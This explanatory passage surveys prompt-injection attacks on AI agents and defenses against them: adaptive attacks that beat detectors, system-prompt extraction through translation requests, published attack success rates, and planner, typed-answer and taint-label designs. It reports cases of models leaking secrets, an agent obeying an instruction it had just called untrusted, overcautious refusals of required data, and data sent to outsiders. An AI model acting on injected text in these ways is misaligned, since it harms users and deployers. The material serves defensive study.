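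The human attackers did even better, succeeding in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search program. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counts as a success for them if any one of them solved it. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, but these counts depend on how many people tried. Public competitions have continued since then, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a large one about indirect injection, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

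A stranger who sends an invoice email has fewer advantages than these attackers did. For example, the search program received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, while the stranger may never learn whether the email worked. But an attacker can practice in private on any publicly available detector and then send only the text that got through. An attacker who doesn't practice may well fail, so Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

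He and colleagues later ran a smaller test of the same kind and found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Without any defense, fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 3.3%, but under adaptive attacks the rate was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% without it. A developer who looked only at the fixed attacks would have concluded that PIGuard removed nine-tenths of the risk.

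### Secrets in the system prompts of 363 models

Nasr and colleagues tested a few models in depth. In a November 2026 study called Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues instead put one simple question to a whole catalog of models. They took every model that reads and writes text on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models from different companies, and removed duplicates, which left 363 models.

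Each target model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, then tried to talk the target into revealing the code while a human researcher steered the agent. An attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. Ordinary software checked for the code and hid it from the agent, so a lenient judge or a cheating attacker could not inflate the results.

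| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Revealed the code | 296 |
| Answered but never revealed it | 50 |
| Could not take part | 17 |
| Total | 363 |

The code therefore leaked from 82% of the models in the catalog, or 86% of those that could take part. Most of them revealed it easily. A single request to translate the instructions into French was enough for 116 models, and another 67 revealed the code when the agent asked for the instructions in simpler English. Neither request resembles a threat. A model receives its instructions and all other input as one stream of text, so it can treat the instructions as another passage to translate.

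French appears often in the results because the agent tried it first. Once a model had revealed the code, the agent moved on, so it tried later methods only on the more resistant models. The study therefore can't show which language or method works best.

The 50 models that resisted are just as important for the one-channel argument, because they have the same single channel as the rest but far stronger learned tendencies. They include GPT-5.5 and every later GPT model in the catalog, up to GPT-6.1 Sol, as well as Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The researcher and the agent spent about 2,700 further conversations on these models, using fake reasoning formats, invented languages, forged system messages and many other methods, and obtained one more code.

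Recently released models can still be vulnerable. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all revealed it. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model running the attack, also revealed it.

Nevan tests a narrower risk than the one an email assistant faces. The attacker typed directly to the model, which had no tools, and the code was a meaningless string. A model might guard a password or a medical record more carefully. One success also shows only that the model once put a user's request above its system prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues accept these limits, but their practical advice still holds: developers shouldn't put secrets in system prompts, and should enforce any behavior that matters with checks outside the model.

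### Developers' published rates

Developers have begun to publish attack success rates for their own models, and the rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the following results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025.

| Attempts | Attack success rate |
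|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% |

That was a good result for its time, since the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. But Opus 4.5 stopped 95% of single attempts and still usually failed against a persistent attacker, so the single-attempt rate alone makes it sound much safer than it was.

The attack success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

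Safeguards made a much bigger difference to Opus 4.8 in May. VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attempts against its browser agent succeeded without them and 0.5% with them. The underlying models also improved on the same test. Without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on sale.

The figures from July and August 2026 are lower still.

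| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% at one attempt, 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | New Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by an OpenAI model | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect attacks | 3.32% |
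| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect attacks | 2.94% |

The Claude results come from Anthropic's system card, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and by TechFeed. The OpenAI results appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Each company chose its own tests, so the table can't show whether Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 resists injection better. Both companies have since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.

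These numbers also can't be used to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.5, because the two models were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic retired the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had almost stopped failing it, according to TechFeed. It developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. The new benchmark covers 28 scenarios and draws on 1,130 attacks that work in many settings. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fair comparison because both figures come from this benchmark. But a stock of existing attacks is closer to a fixed test than to what Nasr and colleagues did, so an attacker who targeted Opus 5 specifically might do better than 2.0%.

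Opus 4.8 shows the danger of relying on such a number. Only 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against it on the new benchmark, yet the text that AI Now planted in a folder of code worked on it. An attacker needs only one text that works and can reuse it. Suppose someone sends the invoice email to 10,000 people whose assistants all have an attack success rate of 0.2% on the benchmark. If that rate held outside the benchmark, about 20 assistants would send out an account number.

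The developers' own statements are consistent with both the low rates and the remaining danger. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, and the figures support that claim of improvement. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate, which Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers not to count on a fix. None of them denies that the rate can keep falling.

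### Training on more varied attacks

The best reply to the one-channel argument is that a low enough rate of successful attacks may be all a developer needs, and that training hasn't reached its limit. In June 2026, He et al. made a case of this kind, arguing that earlier training failed partly because its examples were too similar.

Training the model on new attacks generated by a program may not protect it against other types of attack. In one experiment, the program found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. The model learned to resist those templates, but the success rate of a type of attack it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

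Their own method, RETA, rewards the attacking program for variety as well as success:

1. An attacking model writes injections against an undefended copy of the target model.
2. Another language model describes the strategy behind each injection. A judge then scores, from 1 to 5, how well the strategies already on record explain it.
3. The attacking model earns a reward for novelty, `r_div = 1 − (score − 1)/4`. A familiar trick scores 5 and earns nothing, while an entirely new one scores 1 and earns the full reward.
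4. The successful injections become training material for the model that needs protection. Before each tool call, this model has to write out whether anything it has read is trying to redirect it, and why the call follows from the user's task alone.
5. It earns rewards for not carrying out the injected task, for completing the user's task, and for the quality of its reasoning.

He and colleagues trained on tasks from AgentDyn, a separate set of agent tests, and then ran six kinds of adaptive attack in AgentDojo. The utility figures come from runs with no attack.

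| Defense | Qwen3-4B: attack success | Qwen3-4B: utility | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 61.9% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 63.9% | 18.8% | 45.4% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 64.9% | 5.0% | 46.4% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 60.8% | 3.8% | 45.4% |

The variety of the generated attacks seems to matter. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the six attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against a model trained only on fixed attacks. Training on the generated attacks reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method, which includes written reasoning, reduced it to 7.5%.

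Each attack ran on only 40 cases, though, so an average over six attacks represents 240 runs. RETA's rates work out to seven successful attacks on Qwen3-4B and nine on Llama-3.1-8B, while MetaSecAlign's work out to 30 and 12. The difference on Qwen3-4B is substantial, but the difference on Llama-3.1-8B could easily be chance.

The attacks were also fairly weak. He and colleagues chose cases in which the undefended model was vulnerable, yet the attacks succeeded less than a third of the time even with no defense in place. Against MetaSecAlign, attacks succeeded at most 12.5% of the time here, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. The models and budgets may explain the difference, but RETA hasn't yet been tested against attacks that strong. These tests also used only small models, which fail many ordinary tasks anyway.

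Developers like in-band defenses because they preserve utility. With every defense in the table, the agent could do nearly as much of its normal work as before, and sometimes slightly more. It can still read a message and decide what to do next based on the contents, as it must when a user asks it to do whatever a manager's email requests. Under adaptive attack, however, the agent completed fewer of users' tasks with RETA than with MetaSecAlign (55.8% compared with 69.2% on Qwen3-4B). In some of the failures, it was overcautious and refused to use details from a tool result that the user's task required. The agent also takes longer to answer with RETA, because it writes out its reasoning before each call.

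More seriously, in some successful attacks the model wrote that the injected instruction was untrusted and then made the tool call anyway. The training had rewarded the outcome of the whole run without checking that each call agreed with the reasoning before it. The same model produces both the reasoning and the call after reading the attacker's text, and no separate code stops the call when the two disagree.

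## How does a separate planner keep injected text from choosing actions?

A planner decides which actions an application takes. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the email also makes these decisions, which is how a model trained with RETA could write that an instruction was untrusted and then carry it out anyway. Planner-based designs keep the attacker's text from influencing the choice of actions because the planner either never reads untrusted text or makes its choices before any arrives. In the notation of the one-channel argument, the planner's input no longer includes the tool results, `o`.

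Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six patterns for building narrower agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) finds that all the defenses it classes as deterministic rely on the same idea of keeping the agent from making decisions based on untrusted data.

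These designs differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the agent, and the more flexible ones tend to give weaker guarantees.

### Choosing from a fixed list

In the strictest design, the developer lists in advance every action the application can take, and a model or a simple classifier only picks one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the password or payment settings page. The results of an action never return to the selector, so text in those results can't influence what it picks next.

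A language model can still write the reply. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), which isn't about security, divides the work roughly this way. A planning module decides whether an assistant should ask another question or commit to a suggestion, and a language model puts the decision into words. The separation is incomplete because the language model can also reason over the conversation to refine the final suggestion. A developer who wanted the security benefit would have to remove that ability.

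Suppose the email assistant worked from a fixed list of actions, one of which was "summarize a message". The user asks about the unpaid invoice. The selector reads only this request and picks that action. Ordinary code then fetches the message and gives it to a model that has no tools, and the model's text goes straight to the screen. The planted instruction reaches only the model that writes the summary. It could make the summary false, but that model can't look up an account number or send mail.

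Direct injection is harder to keep out, because the selector has to read the user's message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture retailer whose chatbot compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs one only if the match is close enough. An attacker might craft a message that matches the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to run. The drawback is that the chatbot can't carry out honest customers' requests that the developer didn't foresee.

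The application can also delete the user's message before the model writes its reply. For example, someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to get a large discount. The application turns the request into a database query, deletes the message, and has the model write the quote from the results.

A selector limited to a closed list can still choose a harmful action if it reads untrusted text and the list contains such an action. Wu and Lim (2026) tested this in *Decision Hijacking* on Jev, a commercial model that can't write text. Jev receives a description of a situation and a list of options, then returns its choice and a probability for every option. Wu and Lim adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for indirect injection. In each case, Jev read a tool result containing planted text, then chose between finishing the user's task, calling the user's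 tool again, and taking the attacker's action.

Jev chose the attacker's action in nine cases (1.8%). It never did so when the planted text began with a command to ignore all previous instructions. Wu and Lim then used a program that revised the text up to 24 times per case while tracking Jev's probabilities, which raised the number of successful attacks to 18 (3.5%). Seventeen of the 18 came from a group of 42 cases in which the decision was already close or the attacker controlled most of the text that Jev read. The program had only 72 variations to choose from, so a better one might succeed more often. The developer of an email assistant can't solve this by removing the dangerous option, because the assistant has to be able to send mail.

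### Planning before reading

A fixed list covers only the requests that a developer thought of. In the plan-then-execute pattern, a model writes a new list of actions for each request. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to the pattern, explains that the agent makes its entire plan before it takes in any outside data, then keeps the plan unchanged. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give this plan:

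1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

The blank is the body of the email, so someone who plants text in a calendar entry can change what the boss reads but can't add a recipient or a third step.

For the invoice message, the planner receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes a two-step plan to read the message and then show a summary. The application opens the message only after the planner has written the plan. The model that writes the summary reads the planted instruction and may try to call the account lookup. The plan doesn't include that step, so the code that runs the plan blocks the call.

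Refusing unplanned tool requests matters as much as making the plan. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyzes a very similar case in a formal model of plan-then-execute agents. A user named Alice has an agent that looks up her account number, reads an email and summarizes it. Her plan doesn't include fetching a web page, but the agent has a tool that can, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an address that includes the number. If the model can still request tools while it carries out the plan, and nothing blocks the extra request, the number leaks even though the injected text never changed the plan. In Dongol's corrected version, a runtime monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text.

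Another solution is to give the executing model no way to request a tool. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete program in a small special-purpose language. Ordinary code checks the program and then runs it, and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. The planner gets only one try per request, so if the check fails, the request fails. Sending errors or results back for a revision would give the attacker's text a route to the planner.

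The program may contain branches and loops, which many ordinary requests need. For example, if a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a vacation, the program needs a loop because the number of emails isn't known when the planner writes it.

Untrusted text can still reach the planner in less obvious ways, such as through a poisoned tool description, because the planner normally reads the descriptions before it plans. A system called ACE, as Girrens and Wang describe it, avoids this by having the planner use only the user's request to work out what kinds of tools the job needs. A later step matches those kinds to the installed tools, and the request fails if nothing fits. SPA offers the same method as an option.

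Injected text could also reach the planner through memory. When a user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", the planner has to find yesterday's result, which may contain injected text. SPA shows the planner a description of each stored item but not its contents. The code retrieves the contents only when the plan runs.

The main drawback of planning first is that the steps can't depend on what the agent discovers, except through branches already in the plan. A planner can't write the steps for "do what my manager asks in this message" without reading the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think few requests to an email assistant are like this. They are less optimistic about an assistant that organizes files, where the next command often depends on the result of the last one.

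### Planning with variable names

The dual-model pattern lets a planner keep making decisions after untrusted text has arrived, because it handles the text by name without seeing it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a planner with access to tools and a quarantined model with none. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary code. The invoice request would run as follows:

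1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the message and tells the controller to store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the message. The planner learns only that `$VAR1` is ready.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt.
5. The quarantined model reads the message, including the planted instruction, and writes something. The controller stores this as `$VAR2`.
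6. The planner tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

The planted instruction stops at step 5. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it has no tools and has never received the account number. If it writes a tool call, the controller stores the call as text. Dongol's formal model gives the same result for the dual-model pattern, where an injection can only corrupt an answer.

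The table compares the components in the three designs.

| Design | Component | Reads the email? | Chooses actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Selector | No | Yes, from the list |
| Fixed list | Model that writes the summary | Yes | No |
| Plan-then-execute | Planner | No | Yes, before the email arrives |
| Plan-then-execute | Model that carries out the steps | Yes | Only if the code lets it leave the plan |
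| Dual-model | Planner | No, only the variable names | Yes, at every step |
| Dual-model | Quarantined model | Yes | No |

The planner can also use a value it has never seen. It might use the quarantined model to find an email address in a document, store the address as a variable, and have the controller send mail to the stored address. An attacker may have chosen that address, so the design needs further checks on such values.

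The account number is easy to keep from the quarantined model when the user wants only a summary. If the user wants a reply that draws on other private mail, the model may have to read both that mail and the attacker's message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the model could then hide private information in the draft.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes applications harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it stops protecting them if a single mistake lets the quarantined model's output reach the planner.

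CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends the dual-model pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a Python program, while a quarantined model processes any untrusted data that the program needs to interpret. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the developer's security policies, such as a rule about who may receive private data. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. The planner never sees the tools' results, so it needs an exact description of each tool's output format to write the program.

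### Typed answers

Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the untrusted text. If a user asks for a reminder only when the invoice is overdue, the planner needs a yes or no, not just a variable name. Willison allowed for this in 2023 by letting a quarantined model sort text into fixed categories if code checks that its answer is one of them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Injected text can get a malicious file included in the email, but the file's author could have done the same by supplying a real invoice.

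Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turn this into a general method. Their quarantined model can give the planner four types of value:

- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- one item from a fixed set of phrases that the developer has vetted

None of these can hold a sentence written by an attacker. The quarantined model can return several values, but Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long list of numbers could spell out a message. A whole number of unlimited size could in principle also encode a message, although the planner would have to decode it. A developer can prevent this by setting a narrow range.

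The researchers built three agents for tasks in which the planner needs some information from untrusted text. One of them, a shopping agent, has to consider product reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews.

A calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of possible times, chosen from fixed slots. The description of the meeting stays in a variable that the planner can't read.

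The third agent repairs software from a bug report. The quarantined model reads the report and returns a bug category, a difficulty estimate, and a list of suspicious places in the code, identified by file number and line number. A planner uses this output to write three repair plans. Another model, which has read the report, picks the best plan but returns only its number. Someone who plants text in the report can therefore influence which of the three plans is chosen but can't add a plan of their own.

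The utility figures below come from runs with no attack.

| Agent | Model | Utility without defense | Utility with defense | Attack success without defense | Attack success with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no successes, because a few numbers or time slots hold most of what the planner needs, but the bug-fixing agent lost about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. A line number can show where a fault might be, but not what the program's users expected to happen.

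Each agent faced only one fixed attack text, so a rate of zero would normally be unconvincing. The attack's wording matters much less here, because no sentence can pass through a field that accepts only a number from 0 to 10.

The guarantee covers injected commands but not misleading answers, which Jacob and colleagues treat as a separate problem. A planted instruction could still make the quarantined model return a score of zero for a good product. Taking the median limits the effect of one such review, but not of many. Typed answers help least when the attacker wants the answer itself, as when a candidate hides a line in a CV to get a score of 10 from the recruiter's system.

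### Comparing the agent's actions with a clean plan

The designs so far require a developer to rebuild the agent. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, leave an ordinary agent in place, reading everything, and add a separate planner to check it. Before the agent starts, this planner writes a reference set of the actions that the request should require:

`S_ref = P(I, T) = {a_1, a_2, …, a_k}, where k ≥ 0`

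Here `P` is the planner, `I` is the user's instruction and `T` is the set of tool definitions. Each action `a` consists of a tool and its arguments, which are the values that go into the call. PlanGuard intercepts every call the agent attempts and applies three rules:

1. If the tool and arguments match an action in `S_ref`, the call goes ahead.
2. If the tool doesn't appear anywhere in `S_ref`, PlanGuard blocks the call.
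3. If the tool appears but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

For the invoice request, `S_ref` would contain only the action of reading the message. The agent reads the message, follows the planted instruction and tries to look up the account number. The lookup isn't in `S_ref`, so PlanGuard blocks it.

The email can't add anything to `S_ref` under this formula, because retrieved text isn't an input to `P`. The planner could still choose wrong or unsafe actions. A set has no order or count, so under the first rule an agent could repeat an approved action many times. A poisoned tool description could also influence the planner, because tool definitions are one of its inputs.

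The isolation also doesn't extend to the third rule. The model that judges a difference receives the agent's proposed arguments and stated reasoning. The agent wrote both after reading the attacker's text, so an injection might reach the judge through them. Gong and Deng argue that this would be difficult because most arguments have strict formats, such as dates or currency amounts. The body of an email is an exception because it can contain any text.

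The PlanGuard evaluation used InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both the agent and the defense. The agent was told to carry out any command it found in a tool's result, to make it easier to attack.

| Measure | Direct harm | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defense | 56.9% | 88.7% |
| Attack success, rules 1 and 2 only | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, full PlanGuard | 0% | 0% |
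| False alarms, rules 1 and 2 only | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| False alarms, full PlanGuard | 1.0% | 3.3% |

When PlanGuard had only the first two rules, it blocked any call whose arguments didn't match exactly, even if the planner had written "last_week" and the agent "lastweek". The judging model removed most of these false alarms. The attack success rate was zero with or without it, probably because most of InjecAgent's attacks require a tool that the user's request doesn't. The test therefore reveals little about an attacker who uses the expected tool with different arguments. Gong and Deng discuss adaptive attacks of this kind but didn't run any. They also acknowledge that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not the correct amount or recipient.

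*ActGuard* (2026) uses a looser comparison. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it might need next, and the defense compares the next call with that prediction. This suits tasks that change along the way, and a mismatch doesn't automatically block a call. But the agent makes each prediction from its running history, which can include the attacker's text. An injection could therefore change both the action and the prediction meant to expose it.

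### Revising the plan under checks

In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to keep a clean starting plan while letting the agent depart from it. A planner reads only the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete it, along with a checklist of the arguments for each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a call that books one from London to New York should not match the checklist.

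When the agent attempts a call that isn't in the plan, a model puts the tool into one of three classes, borrowed from the permissions in an operating system:

- Read: the tool only retrieves information, and the call goes ahead.
- Write: the tool changes data. A model judges whether the call fits the user's original request.
- Execute: the tool affects something or someone outside, for example by sending an email. The model makes the same judgment.

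If the judging model approves a call, DRIFT adds it to the plan; otherwise, DRIFT asks the user. An isolator also searches each tool's result for instructions that conflict with the user's request and removes them before the result enters the agent's memory.

Li and colleagues recognize that if the decision to amend a plan depends on outside text, an attacker can target that decision. The isolator is meant to keep such text out, but it is a language model that looks for suspicious passages, much like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues beat with adaptive attacks.

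The email assistant example shows how much DRIFT's protection depends on how the model classes each action. Looking up the account number only reads data, so DRIFT would allow it even though the user never asked for it. Sending the number by email would count as "execute", and the model would have to judge it. Fetching a web page is harder to class because it looks like reading but can also leak data. If the model classed it as "read", DRIFT would allow a fetch that leaks the number without further checks.

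### A planner that reads the page

A component called a planner may still read untrusted text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a browser agent with three layers of defense. The Sentinel, which runs in the browser, blocks pages with hidden text. Next, a language model called the Deep Planner reads the remaining text of the page, looks for signs of manipulation, and writes the plan. The Origin Guard is ordinary code that checks every request the agent makes. It allows only approved sites, and it blocks changes to data if the user's task only requires reading.

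Lan and Kaul tested the layers on nearly 680 attacks that they had prepared themselves.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sentinel | 86.9% |
| Sentinel and Deep Planner | 39.2% |
| All three | 0.88% |

The Deep Planner stopped attacks by detecting them, but about two in five got past it. It writes its plan from the same page it inspects, so an attack it fails to recognize can influence the plan. The Origin Guard stopped nearly all of the attacks that got past the planner. It doesn't need to recognize an injection because it only compares each request with fixed rules.

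Text on a page can influence even the Origin Guard. The guard permits changes to data only when the system has classified the task as "read-write", and the researchers found that polite, businesslike text on a page could cause that classification. In a separate test of attacks written in this style, 2% succeeded. The system could remove this influence by classifying the task from the user's request alone, before it opens any page.

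Vardanyan (2025) reaches a similar view in *Building Browser Agents*, based on a year of running a commercial browser agent, and argues for specialized tools with safety limits in code. Vardanyan founded the company that makes the agent, and relies more on experience and published incidents than on controlled tests of the limits.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examines LLaMAR, a system for controlling teams of robots that has the same weakness as the Deep Planner. LLaMAR's Planner, Actor and Verifier modules all read one shared prompt that contains the task, the robots' observations and their memory. Text that a robot sees in its surroundings can therefore reach the modules that plan, act and check the result.

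A planner can also lose its isolation when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. An orchestrator took the user's request and passed work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants' details. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

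The planners of the orchestrator and the database agent never received the planted text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the entire request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

In the researchers' corrected version, an agent that delegates work has to send the instruction and the data separately. The receiving planner reads the instruction but sees only the names of the data values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator can't paste the summary into the instruction.

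## What can still go wrong once the plan is fixed?

A fixed plan settles which actions an application should take, but untrusted text can still affect the values in those actions and what people read afterward. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarize the invoice message and email the summary to Anna, a colleague. The plan is to read the message, summarize it, and send the summary. The invoice's sender can't add a step to this plan but can still cause harm in several ways.

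| What remains | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrupted arguments in a permitted call | The summary mailed to Anna gives the attacker's bank details as the ones to pay |
| Extra calls | The model that writes the summary still has the web tool, and requests an address containing the account number |
| Leaks through timing, errors or refusals | The sender can tell from a delay or an error whether the user's records hold an account number |
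| Misleading text | The summary on the user's screen states that the user has approved the invoice |
| Wrongly trusted input | The user pastes part of the sender's message into the request, and the planner follows it |

Gong and Deng distinguish attacks that make an agent call an unrelated tool from attacks that change the arguments passed to the correct tool. In their example, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and an injection changes the path to the system's root folder. A planner can prevent this by writing the path into the plan. It can't do this when the value has to come from text the attacker wrote, such as the amount on an invoice.

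An attacker may need to control only one part of one tool's response, such as the product details that a merchant supplies to a store. In *PIPES* (2026), the user's request, the tools and the rest of the response stay the same, and the attacker uses that one part to convey information it was never meant to carry. This gives the agent a false picture of its environment. If the plan has branches, the agent could then take the wrong one.

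### Taint labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner that attaches a taint label to everything an agent reads and checks the labels before each tool call. The integrity part of a label marks whether the value came from a trusted (T) or untrusted (U) source, and the confidentiality part lists the people who may read it.

When the agent makes a new value out of several others, FIDES combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

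`T ⊔ U = U`

`{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}`

A result is labeled untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because nobody can tell which parts the model used.

FIDES then applies two policies:

- Trusted action: the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.
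- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, requires a tool that sends data out to satisfy only one of the two.

Suppose a single model handles the invoice request, reads the message and follows the planted instruction to email out the account number. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it. Only the user is allowed to read the account number.

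| Step | Label of the source | Label of everything the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the user's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| Read the invoice message | (U, {user, sender}) | (U, {user, sender}) |
| Look up the account number | (T, {user}) | (U, {user}) |

The last entry is the join of the two labels before it:

`(U, {user, sender}) ⊔ (T, {user}) = (U, {user})`

The model now tries to email the number to the sender. FIDES blocks the call, however persuasive the message was. The trusted-action policy rejects it because the label contains U, and the permitted-flow policy rejects it because the sender isn't in `{user}`.

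If the planted instruction had only asked the assistant to mail the message back to its sender, the call would have satisfied the policy on permitted data flows. Nothing would have leaked, but the assistant would have sent mail its user never wanted.

The same calculation would block the copy for Anna. Once the model has read the message, its context is untrusted, and Anna isn't one of the message's readers. FIDES avoids this by storing the message in a variable, as in the dual-model pattern, so that the planner's label stays (T, everyone). It hides only data that would make that label more restrictive. A quarantined model writes the summary into a second variable labeled (U, {user, sender}). The call that mails the summary to Anna satisfies the trusted-action policy because the choice of tool and recipient came from the user's request alone. But the developer has to allow an untrusted body.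 Costa and colleagues note that an instruction in an email could therefore still produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require the body to be trusted, but then Anna would get no summary.

FIDES labels can also record a value's type. When a quarantined model returns only true or false, the label shows that the untrusted text supplied just one bit. A developer can decide that one bit is too little to carry an injection and allow a consequential action to depend on that value.

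When the planner needs the full text, the follow-up system can ask the user to endorse it, which changes the text's label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten jobs that each need permission, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if an attacker has planted an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, the endorsement covers that job too.

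If the first label is wrong, every later calculation is too. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a request causes the same error. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, though an outside supplier may have written them. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, ranks tool descriptions as less trustworthy than even raw web pages.

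### Biba's integrity rule

The trusted-action policy applies a much older idea, the Biba model of data integrity from the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues describe its two rules:

1. A component that reads data of lower integrity drops to that level itself.
2. A component may not write to anything above its own level.

For an agent, this means a model that has read untrusted data may not authorize a sensitive action. Both rules are necessary because the first marks the model as contaminated by the invoice message, and the second stops the contaminated model from sending mail. The model can regain its level only if someone on a trusted channel, such as the user, endorses what it has read. Biba's rules cover only integrity, so FIDES needs a separate policy for confidentiality.

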